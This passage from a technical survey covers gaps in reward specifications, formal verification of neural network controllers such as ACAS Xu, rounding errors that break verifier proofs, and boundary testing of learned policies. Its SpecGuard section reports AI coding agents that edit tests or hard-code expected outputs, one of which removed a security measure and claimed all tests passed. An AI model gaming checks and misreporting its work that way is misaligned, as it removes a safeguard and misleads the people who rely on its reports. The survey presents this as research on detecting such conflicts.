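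A flexible rule is riskier as a reward, because training favors whatever satisfies it most easily. For example, a language model learning to write sorting programs might be rewarded if the output is in ascending order. This specification covers every input, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A solver can check for this weakness by searching for an input x with two different outputs, y and y′, that both meet the specification. For the list [3, 1], it could return [] and [1, 3]. If the designer adds that the output must contain each number as often as the input does, only [1, 3] remains. The designer can ignore the result when both outputs are equally good, as with two routes of the same length.

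Tests are another kind of incomplete specification, since each one gives the required result for a single example. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studies programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description. AI agents given such a task often edit the tests or write the expected outputs directly into the program instead of reporting the conflict. In one case, a corrupted test required removing a security measure that the description said to keep. The agent removed it and reported that all tests passed.

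SpecGuard looks for the contradiction before an agent starts work. It uses a language model in three separate roles:

- The first reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes down the intended behaviour as an executable function in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs.
- The second translates the tests into Lean.
- The third connects the two, so that each test runs against the intended behaviour.

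If the function fails a test, Lean proves that no program can agree with both translations. This is the overlap check again, with the description as one rule and the tests as the other. The proof doesn't guarantee that the translations are faithful. In a manual audit of 60 successful proofs, 52 used faithful translations, 2 used weak ones and 6 used spurious ones.

The main experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, with tests that the researchers had corrupted on purpose. For comparison, the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also judged each task directly, by a majority of five votes:

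| Result | SpecGuard | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| conflict detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| conflict proved (included above) | 51.1% | – |
| corrupted task passed as sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| sound task reported as a conflict | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With this model, SpecGuard detected no more conflicts than direct judgement and raised more false alarms. But it provides a proof for most of the conflicts it finds, and it reports that it can't decide in cases where the direct judge gives a confident wrong answer. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it detected 72.8% of conflicts, the highest share among the four models in the study, but the proportion with a proof was no higher than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

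An inconclusive result can be a useful warning. A developer who held back tasks with inconclusive results as well as those with detected conflicts would catch about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but would also hold back roughly 24% of the sound ones. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69% came from connecting the two translations and none came from Lean's proof checking.

#### Where the description is silent

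In 51 of the 349 tasks, the corrupted test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions. Biyani and Dvijotham note that "inconclusive" is the right answer for these tests, because neither result contradicts the description. SpecGuard gave that answer in 56.9% of runs on them and produced a proof of a conflict in another 32.0%.

These proofs count as successes in the experiment because the researchers know that they corrupted the tests. But a proof requires the Lean function to return a definite result for the tested case, and the description doesn't give one. The language model must have supplied it, perhaps by inferring it from the existing code. That result may well be what the task's author wanted, but it is also a default, like a reward of zero for a car at exactly 30. The proof therefore shows only that the test disagrees with the model's choice.

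SpecGuard was inconclusive more often on naturally occurring conflicts. The researchers collected 22 of these from recent GitHub projects, without selecting those that would be easy to formalize. SpecGuard reported nine conflicts, eight of them with a proof, passed one task as sound, and was inconclusive on twelve. With so few cases, the rates are very uncertain, but about half of such conflicts may still need a person to look at them.

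### Variables nobody declared

All of these checks cover only the variables and values that somebody declared. Suppose the designer fills the four groups in the gap for dry and wet roads, and the solver confirms that the rules are complete. The reward on an icy road then depends on whether the sensor code happens to classify ice as dry or wet. The solver can't report this as a missing case because no variable in the formula represents ice. An incomplete list of values has the same effect. If the declaration of Slewing had contained only two values, the A-7 checker would have approved all nine rows that lacked the third.

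In a simulated environment, the designer can at least go through every quantity the simulator tracks and ask whether the reward should depend on it. This would reveal, for example, that the rules ignore road temperature, but only if the simulator tracks it.

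## Proving properties of a learned policy up to its boundaries

After training, an engineer can try to prove that a policy meets a requirement for every input in some range. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It either proves that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output, returns one that does as a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the rules of a yearly contest for verifiers. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

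A verifier examines only the inputs in the stated set. Take the automatic brake from section 5, which must give a command of 0 beyond 45 metres and 1 below 35 metres. This small network does so:

command = 1 − 0.1 · ReLU(d − 35) + 0.1 · ReLU(d − 45),

where d is the distance and ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0. Each ReLU is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once the verifier has fixed which ones are on, the network is a straight line and easy to check. Below 35 metres both are off and the command is 1. Above 45 metres both are on and the command is 0, which proves both rules.

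A network with four ReLUs could brake fully at 40 metres, release the brake completely at 37 and brake fully again at 35. The same two proofs would succeed for it, because neither rule covers the distances in between.

Engineers sometimes have to leave such a gap on purpose. If the two rules met at 40 metres, no continuous network could satisfy both, and the verifier would always return a counterexample close to 40. To get a proof, the engineer would have to exempt a range of distances from both rules, at least as wide as the network's transition band.

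Strict inequalities cause a smaller problem. Many verifiers work with "at most" and "at least", so an engineer may have to rewrite "below 30" and "above 30" in that form. The value 30, which was in neither set, is then in both.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The most common test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that advises unmanned aircraft on turns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that ACAS Xu's optimised table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks, an early prototype, need less than 3 megabytes.

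Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options).

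Every network has 300 ReLUs, so trying every combination of on and off could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU equations and repairs these one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the same ReLU keeps needing repair. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere, and splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

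The researchers wrote ten properties as ranges with endpoints. These are five of them:

| Requirement | Some of the input limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | distance 1,500–1,800 ft, heading at least 3.10 radians | proved for 42 networks |
| intruder close on the left: "strong right" | distance 250–400 ft | proved for 1 network |
| intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | distance at least 55,947.691 ft | violated in 35 of 36 networks |
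| large vertical separation: no strong turn | all distances up to 60,760 ft | no answer |
| large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | intruder behind and to the right | violated in the 1 network tested |

The two kinds of violation had different causes. In the last row, the network disagreed with the table on the counterexample input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In the third row, the property itself was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

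The proofs cover a small part of the possible encounters. The range for the approaching intruder in the first row is about one forty-millionth of the operating range by volume. It contains some of the most dangerous encounters, but an intruder 1,900 feet away is outside it.

That range also stops where the system's angle measurement wraps around. Headings run from −π to π, and both ends mean the same direction, straight towards the aircraft. The property covers headings from 3.10 to π, which is up to 2.4 degrees to one side of head-on. An intruder one degree to the other side has a heading of about −3.12, so the proof doesn't cover it. Another of the ten properties does include both sides of the wraparound, but for the direction to the intruder rather than its heading.

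### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these proofs concerns a single advisory, but whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move and on later advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the networks with a model of the aircraft's motion (a closed-loop analysis). They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least work under these conditions.

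They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The rounding makes the number of possible inputs finite, so a computer can run the network on each one instead of analyzing its ReLUs. It isn't a model of sensor error.

The search then ran backwards from near collisions, which Bak and Tran divided into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, the program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions at which the network would have given the necessary command. It repeated this step until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, too far for the system to be active. If the aircraft got that far apart, the program had found an encounter that ended in a near collision. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters without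 rounding to see whether the original networks failed too.

They did, and the first failures appeared within a minute. The paper describes four:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but too late |
| 114 | 1,100 | the aircraft was clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back |
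| 964 | 1,198 | the system kept advising right turns in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn |

The first failure comes from the edge of the operating region. Beyond 60,760 feet the system always gives "clear of conflict", which leaves a slow aircraft too little time to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

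In the last failure, the advice changed when the intruder's direction wrapped from −π to π. The intruder had barely moved relative to the aircraft, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause. Even if a network is continuous in the number θ, its output can jump at this direction because its outputs for −π and π need not agree.

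The choice among the 45 networks also has thresholds. According to the published record of the third failure, the system selects the network for the nearest of the nine times, and at a tie, such as 70 seconds between 60 and 80, it selects the lower one. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as one of the nine times, where Bak and Tran list 50. With the same rule for ties, the two lists would lead to different networks from 31 to 35 seconds and from 51 to 55 seconds.

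Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for cases where the aircraft's own speed is 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so an aircraft would need to round its inputs in the same way. The model also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft meet head-on, each flying at 1,100 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in under half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. A similar encounter that starts slightly earlier would often reveal the problem, but the proof doesn't cover the time between checks.

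Random simulation would have missed some of the failures. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. Even in 150 million encounters, the plane's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second in a near collision, while the backward search found a level-flight failure at 882 feet per second.

### Small controllers and current tools

Simpler controllers can also be hardest to verify at a boundary. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. *Verisig* (2018) combines a trained network with the equations for the car and tries to prove that the total reward is at least 90. Most proofs took 10 to 15 minutes, but those for starting positions at either end of the range took longer because the car could reach the lowest permitted position, which split the model into several cases. According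 to *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), the result covers a subset of starting positions, within −0.59 to −0.4, that excludes −0.6.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) converts a trained network into a decision tree, which compares measurements with explicit thresholds. The tree has no gaps at its thresholds because every number falls on one branch or the other. Verification still found a counterexample to the tree's correctness in a toy version of the game Pong. The researchers showed that making the paddle slightly longer would eliminate the counterexample, though this changes the game, not the policy.

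The ACAS Xu networks were still a benchmark in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, whereas some of the original runs had taken days or never finished. Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition. Researchers also often work with simplified versions of the real system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses HCAS and VCAS, open-source networks that it describes as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early prototypes.

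Closed-loop proofs still tend to cover only small sets of starting states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, unchanged from the previous year. In one benchmark, a cruise controller must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds when the car ahead slows down. The controlled car's speed starts between 30 and 30.2, so a proof wouldn't cover a car that starts at 30.3 or a collision after 5.1 seconds. One of the tools, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, although in the benchmark it acts every 0.1 seconds.

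### Rounding errors near a threshold

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 in double precision if the computer adds first. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores on two processors, and near a threshold the difference can change the action.

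Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to refute a verifier's claims. They worked with image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier that should find either a proof or a counterexample. For each image, MIPVerify had to determine whether small changes to the pixels could alter the classification. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove that its classification is stable.
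2. Find the permitted change that comes closest to altering the classification.
3. Add tiny random changes until rounding error alters it.

They tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the same arithmetic, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest but least accurate implementation accounted for 32 of the 82.

The rate would presumably be far lower for a controller in normal use, where nobody is searching for such inputs. But a controller may spend much of its time near a threshold if the reward leads it there, as in section 3. To limit rounding error, Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct results.

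Jia and Rinard warn that rounding errors can still invalidate a property proved with a margin, such as requiring the winning score to be ahead by 0.001, because some networks amplify those errors. A verifier can instead calculate upper and lower limits that include the rounding error, but the limits then apply only to a particular way of running the network. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by running the networks instead of analysing them, but a different processor on board the aircraft could still round a near-tie differently.

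Tolerances in the checking procedure can also create errors. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that came close enough to meeting the conditions. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a distance of 35.00005 metres could count as a violation of the rule for "at most 35 metres", although it lies in the gap. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right. Since 2026, the input has to meet its conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 can still earn points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the status of a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

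### Barrier functions on the zero level

Some closed-loop proofs use a barrier function, b, which is at least 0 in the safe region and negative outside it. If the policy never lets b fall when it is exactly 0, then under mild conditions the system can't leave the safe region. The proof therefore depends on what happens at the boundary.

The usual test multiplies the gradient of b, the direction in which it rises fastest, by the system's velocity. A barrier function built from ReLUs consists of flat pieces and has no gradient at the creases between them. Suppose a small robot has to stay inside the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1. The function

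b = 1 − |x| − |y|

is a ReLU network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its gradient is (−1, −1) on the upper right side of the diamond and (−1, 1) on the lower right side. At the corner (1, 0), where they meet, it has none.

Suppose the policy moves the robot with velocity (1, −1) when y is at least 0 and (1, 1) when y is below 0. On both sides of the corner, the robot slides along the boundary and b stays at 0, so the policy passes the test there. At the corner itself, the velocity (1, −1) makes b fall at a rate of 2 and the robot leaves the diamond. The policy would therefore pass a test that skipped the corner because b has no gradient there.

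An exact method checks each flat piece that the zero level crosses, and the gradient is constant within each piece. At a crease, the method can use the gradient of the piece that the robot is about to enter. Here that gradient is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the velocity is −2, which exposes the failure. If the velocity changed continuously, the results on the two sides would also determine the result at the corner. But a policy that picks the action with the best score can switch abruptly, as this one does.

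Exact verification is difficult because a ReLU network can have many linear pieces. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) adds a training penalty that reduces the number of pieces at the safety boundary, and uses faster approximate checks to limit the exact work. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a barrier function to be valid, so a violation proves that the function is invalid. The policy may still be safe, since a different barrier function could work.

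### Lyapunov functions near the target and at the outer edge

Finding a Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. It falls more slowly as the system nears the target. For example, if V = x² and the system moves at velocity −x, V changes at a rate of −2x². A verifier that can confirm only rates below −0.0001 therefore fails for every x within about 0.007 of the target.

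Many proofs therefore treat the region around the target separately. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) proves that V falls wherever it lies between two values, c₁ and c₂, and leaves out the states with V below c₁. Since V falls at c₁, the system can't leave this excluded region once it enters. If the region were a rectangle, the system might leave it near a corner. The proof shows that the system reaches the excluded region and stays there, but not that it comes to rest at the target.

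*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the centre too, using a mathematical bound near the target and a solver for the surrounding shell and the outer boundary. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) likewise constructs part of the Lyapunov function V so that V is guaranteed to decrease near the target.

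The outer edge of the verified region needs a separate argument because V can decrease even as the system leaves that region. Suppose V = x² + y² and the verifier has confirmed that V decreases everywhere in the square where x and y are between −1 and 1. A system at (0.9, 0.9), where V is 1.62, could move to (1.1, 0.5), where V is only 1.46. It would then be outside the square, where its behavior is unverified. The guarantee holds only inside the circle V < 1, which covers about 79% of the square.

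When a controller acts in steps, the system could also cross the edge of the verified region in a single step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore considers a larger region that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the verified region. It certifies the states where the Lyapunov function V is below a value c, which must be below a limit c*. Both inequalities are strict, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what happens exactly at the limit.

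If V is a ReLU network, it has creases too. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that V can fall everywhere inside the flat pieces but stay constant along a crease, so a system on the crease might never reach the target. With an additional assumption, checking the insides of the pieces is enough.

### Checking behaviour inside a gap

If a property's input range includes a threshold, a successful proof shows that the policy satisfies the property there, whatever default the reward code had. The verifier examines the trained weights and doesn't need the reward function. But it doesn't detect inputs that the engineer left out of every property. The engineer can find those by applying the completeness check from section 7 to the input ranges. For the brake, the check would return distances between 35 and 45 metres.

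The engineer could require only that the brake never eases off as the obstacle gets closer, without choosing an exact command for each of these distances. The verifier then needs two copies of the network, one for each of two distances, and searches for a pair in which the closer distance has the lower command. For the faulty brake, it could return 37 and 40 metres. Katz and colleagues describe a similar two-copy check, but they could complete it only for small networks because it doubles the number of ReLUs.

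This requirement would still permit a brake that stays off until 35.1 metres, so the designer would also need to specify the latest distance at which braking may begin.

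## Testing at and around boundaries

Testing means running a program or policy on selected inputs and looking at the results. It works for networks that are too large to verify and for simulators that nobody can describe in equations, but it reveals nothing about untested inputs. If failures occur only in a narrow band around a threshold, finding them depends mostly on how the tester chooses the inputs.

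### The threshold and its neighbours

The textbook method, boundary value analysis, is to test the threshold itself, the value one step below it and the value one step above it. Suppose speeds are whole numbers and the designer has decided that 30 is within the limit, so the reward is +1 up to 30 and −1 above. These are the results for the correct condition and five faulty versions:

| Condition for +1 | Reward at 29 | At 30 | At 31 |
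|---|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 30 (correct) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| v < 30 | +1 | **−1** | −1 |
| v < 30, with 30 falling through to 0 | +1 | **0** | −1 |
| v ≤ 31 | +1 | +1 | **+1** |
| v < 300 | +1 | +1 | **+1** |
| v = 30 | **−1** | +1 | −1 |

All three tests are necessary because each detects a fault that the other two miss. Tests at 20 and 35, which look like typical slow and fast driving, would miss three of the five faults.

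The number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that adds two integers. Testing every combination of five values for each integer (the minimum, the maximum, the value next to each and an ordinary value) takes 25 tests. Ten inputs would take almost 10 million. Testers can vary one input at a time, which takes only 41 tests for ten inputs, but they miss gaps where several conditions meet, such as fast driving on a wet road.

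### How large one step is

One step is 1 for a whole-number speed. For a floating-point speed, the smallest step depends on the format and the size of the number. Near 30, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. Python's `math.nextafter(30, 0)` returns the largest double-precision number below 30.

A sensor can make the step much larger. Leveson's altimeter reports whole feet, so a test of the altitude switch half a foot below its threshold would use a reading the altimeter never sends. If the software converts or averages readings before comparing them with the threshold, the tester needs to know which values that calculation can produce.

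For a rule about duration, the step between test values is one control period. With a sample every 0.2 seconds, the test values for a 0.4-second threshold are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. Rounding can still change the result. Adding 0.1 three times in double precision gives slightly more than 0.3, so a program that measures time this way finds that a condition lasting exactly 0.3 seconds has exceeded a 0.3-second limit.

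The control period also affects tests of whole runs. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and taking 50 readings per second moves 0.4 metres between readings. If it starts 50 metres from an obstacle, one of its readings is exactly 40 metres. If it starts at 50.1 metres, the readings go from 40.1 to 39.7, and the run doesn't test the threshold itself.

Learned policies need more than three tests, because the change in behaviour may not happen exactly at the threshold. The brake network from section 5 could have a transition band only 0.2 metres wide. If the band ran from 39.4 to 39.6 metres, tests at 39, 40 and 41 metres would all miss it. Just 21 tests, spaced 0.1 metres apart from 39 to 41 metres, would find it.

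### Comparison with random testing

Random testing is the obvious alternative, since it needs no thresholds. Suppose a policy fails only in a band that covers 0.1% of the input range, such as speeds from 29.98 to 30.02 in a range from 0 to 40. The probability that n uniform random tests all miss the band is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, n has to satisfy

1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2,

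which means 2,995 tests. A tester who knows the threshold needs one.

Random tests practically never hit an exact value in a continuous range. Python's random-number function returns one of 2⁵³ equally spaced values, and only one of them gives exactly 30 when scaled to the range from 0 to 40. At a million tests per second, hitting it would take about 285 years on average. But if speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 40, 122 random tests are enough for a 95% chance of testing 30.

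These figures assume that the failures are at the threshold. If 1% of inputs fail and the failures are spread evenly over the range, 100 tests have a 63% chance of finding one, wherever the tester puts them. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared random sampling with dividing the input range into parts and testing each part separately, and found that dividing the range helped little. Boundary tests are worthwhile because programmers often make mistakes at thresholds, but a learned policy can fail anywhere, so it needs random tests as well.

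### Finding boundaries that nobody wrote down

Boundary value analysis starts from a list of thresholds. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) introduced a method for cases where the specification is incomplete, inconsistent or missing. Testers look for pairs of inputs that are close together but have very different outputs. A common measure is the program derivative,

PD(a, b) = (distance between the outputs) / (distance between the inputs).

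For the speed reward, the pair 10 and 12 has a value of 0 because both speeds earn +1. The pair 29 and 31 has a value of 2/2 = 1, and the pair 29.9 and 30.1 has 2/0.2 = 10. The inputs don't have to be numbers. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) applies the measure to dates written as text and counts how many characters differ. The dates 28 February 2021 and 29 February 2021 differ by one character, but a program prints back the first and rejects the second.

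A simple search of this kind can find the gap at 30 without being given the number. Suppose the reward falls through to 0 there. The search starts with 10 and 40, which earn +1 and −1, and tests the midpoint, 25. That also earns +1, so 25 replaces 10. The search keeps halving the interval, always keeping two speeds with different rewards. After about 53 halvings, the two speeds are neighbouring double-precision numbers. Every speed below 30 earns +1 and every speed above it earns −1, so one of the two must be exactly 30, where the reward is 0. The search would not work if both rules gave +1, because all speeds other than 30 would earn the same reward and no two of them would show where the gap is.

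Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto automated the search for boundaries in programs with several inputs. The tool in their *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) samples inputs broadly, searches for pairs with a high program derivative and ranks them for a tester. They later applied the approach to 613 functions from the standard library of the programming language Julia, and found pairs showing diverse boundary behaviour in over 70% of the functions.

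Ranking by the derivative alone tends to return many variants of the same boundary. *SETBVE* (2026) therefore keeps an archive with one place for each type of pair, such as a pair with one valid and one rejected input:

1. Generate random pairs and keep the one with the highest derivative of each type.
2. Change a stored pair by moving its inputs closer together and shifting one of them at random. Keep the result if it is a new type or beats the stored pair of its type.
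3. Search around the best pairs for further points along the same boundary.

In tests on ten programs, it found more types of boundary than the earlier tool, with only a small loss in the derivative. For a program that handles dates, its versions found about 52–80% of the types discovered across all runs, compared with 5.47% for the earlier tool. The first step alone did about as well as the full method. All ten programs were small and took whole numbers as inputs, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a control policy.

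### The frontier of a learned system

For a learned system, a small change in output may be harmless, so some researchers look for the point at which the system starts to fail. DeepJanus, the tool in Riccio and Tonella's *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), searches for pairs of similar inputs of which the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. One of its test subjects was a network that steers a simulated car:

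1. Take a road on which the car stays in its lane, copy it and move one of the points that define the copy's shape.
2. Simulate both drives. The score of a drive is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, so it is negative if the car leaves the lane.
3. Multiply the two scores. A negative product means that the car failed on exactly one of the roads, so the pair is on the frontier.
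4. Store frontier pairs, with a preference for two roads that are close to each other but unlike those already stored.
5. Change the most promising pairs and repeat from step 2.

The scoring rule has its own boundary case. According to the description, a score is positive if the car behaves as expected and negative otherwise, which leaves out a car whose centre is exactly on the edge of the lane. That car's score is 0, so the product of the two scores is also 0. The formula counts any pair whose product isn't positive as a frontier pair, even if the car stayed well inside the lane on the other road. A simulated car will rarely be exactly on the edge, so this probably didn't affect the results.

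Riccio and Tonella compared a network trained on 30 varied roads with one trained on a single wavy road. Almost all the frontier roads for the better network had curves too tight for American road design guidelines, which recommend a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour. The weaker network also failed on many roads that met the guidelines. In a less reassuring result, a handwritten-digit classifier with 99.11% accuracy misread 90 images from its frontier, and people still recognized the intended digit in 69 of them.

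Weißl and colleagues direct the search towards one chosen boundary. Their tool, Mimicry, finds the class that an image classifier ranks second for an image, then blends in features of that class until the top two classes are about equally likely. On the most complex set of images, 7% of its results had drifted from the original class, compared with 59% for an older tool. The same idea could help test a policy that scores braking and coasting, since its action changes where the two scores are equal.

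### Starting an agent close to failure

A policy that drives well rarely gets into a dangerous situation, so ordinary test runs say little about how it would get out of one. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, put the agent into such situations on purpose. They tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.:

1. Search through sequences of actions. Whenever the character dies, go back and try a different action, until one sequence completes the level.
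2. Mark the states on this route where an alternative action led to a dead end. These are the boundary states.
3. Replay the route up to a boundary state, then let the agent choose the next 40 actions. The test fails if the character dies.
4. Repeat from a few steps before and after each boundary state.

The tests start from states on the successful route because any agent would fail a test that starts where every action leads to death. If the game is random, the search has to repeat each action. It needs 22 repetitions (ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9) for a 90% chance of seeing an outcome of 10% probability at least once.

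An agent with only two actions, running and jumping to the right, failed about 10% of the tests that started at boundary states, while the agent with the most actions failed about 38%. Some failures appeared only in tests that started a few steps from a boundary state, as boundary value analysis would predict. Across all agents and stages of training, higher reward correlated with fewer deaths (−0.7), but the agent with the most actions still died often. Tappler and colleagues suggest that its penalty for losing a life may have been too small, so such tests can also reveal problems in a reward function.

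Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, choose only the starting conditions of each test. Many older methods look for tests with low rewards, but rewards don't guide the search if the agent is good. In Cart Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, every successful run has exactly the same reward. Their method, PRT, tries to place each new test as far as possible from earlier ones. If the tests so far are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next one is at 1, which is 0.3 away from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that is at 0.5.

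PRT therefore tests the ends of each range early, which are often the hardest conditions, such as the highest starting speed. When the hardest condition is in the middle, the tester can rearrange the scale to put it at an end. PRT needed less than half as much testing as random selection to find a first failure. The failures formed either blocks or isolated points. Blocks are easy to hit once a tester has guessed where the task is hardest, but PRT relies on spreading its tests evenly to find isolated points.

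### Falsification

If the requirement is a temporal-logic formula, a search can minimize the formula's robustness value to find a run that violates it. This is called falsification. Suppose a car must stop at least 5 metres from an obstacle, and its policy starts braking 40 metres away, slowing the car by 6 metres per second every second. From a speed of u metres per second, the car needs u²/12 metres to stop, so the robustness value is 40 − u²/12 − 5.

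| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness value (m) | 26.7 | 16.3 | 1.7 | −1.8 |

The program simulates a run, calculates the value and passes it to an optimizer, which proposes the next speed. The program stops at the first negative value, here at a speed of 21, because that run is a counterexample. Even if it finds no counterexample in its allotted runs, the policy may still be unsafe.

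This works because the values get gradually worse as the inputs approach the failure. If the policy braked correctly except when a reading was exactly 40 metres, runs with readings of 39.9 or 40.1 would look safe, and nothing in them would direct the optimizer to 40. *Mathematical Execution* (2016) solves this for ordinary code by minimizing the distance to the threshold. For speed thresholds at 20 and 30, the optimizer could minimize |v − 20| · |v − 30|, which is 0 only at those two speeds. The method also works for quantities that the code calculates along the way. In the paper's example, which has thresholds at x = 1 and y = 4, the inputs that reach them are −3, 1 and 2. But the thresholds have to be written in the code, and a network's weights don't contain any.

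The results of a search also depend on how accurate the simulator is. Some developers now test robot policies in world models, which are networks that predict how the surroundings respond. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checks whether such a model reproduces the boundary between success and failure. It takes pairs of nearby conditions, such as an object in two slightly different positions, and compares the change in the policy's success rate in the world model with the change in a reference environment. If the rate falls from 80% to 30% in the reference environment but only from 70% to 60% in the world model, the model gets the direction right but understates the drop by 40 percentage points. A tester who relied on that model would underestimate how close the policy was to failing.

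### Why training results don't reveal such faults

Developers often take a rising reward during training and good performance from the finished policy as good signs. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much these signs show. Their "boundary" is the software interface between the environment, which simulates the robot, and the trainer, which updates the policy, rather than a numerical threshold. Their system, PlugRL, sends every observation, action and reward across this interface as a message, so they could deliberately change individual values.

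The experiments used four simulated tasks and up to 23 types of fault in these messages. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, its value from the previous step or a value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded a value, falsely reported the end of an episode or skipped a step. Each fault changed one value, a certain share of the values or all of them, and every version ran with three random seeds.

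The usual checks missed most of these faults. When a fault affected up to 10% of the values, checking that reward rose by a minimum amount caught at most one run in ten, and comparing against ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the minimum-rise check caught only 33–48% of runs, depending on the task. One fault set every reward to zero. On two of the tasks, zero is the best possible total, so the training log showed a perfect score while the policies performed very badly.

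Testing the finished policies in a clean environment didn't help much either. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. One reason is that rewards already vary widely between random seeds. On Pendulum, one of the tasks, a single changed value typically moved the final reward by 15, while the standard deviation between seeds was 11.

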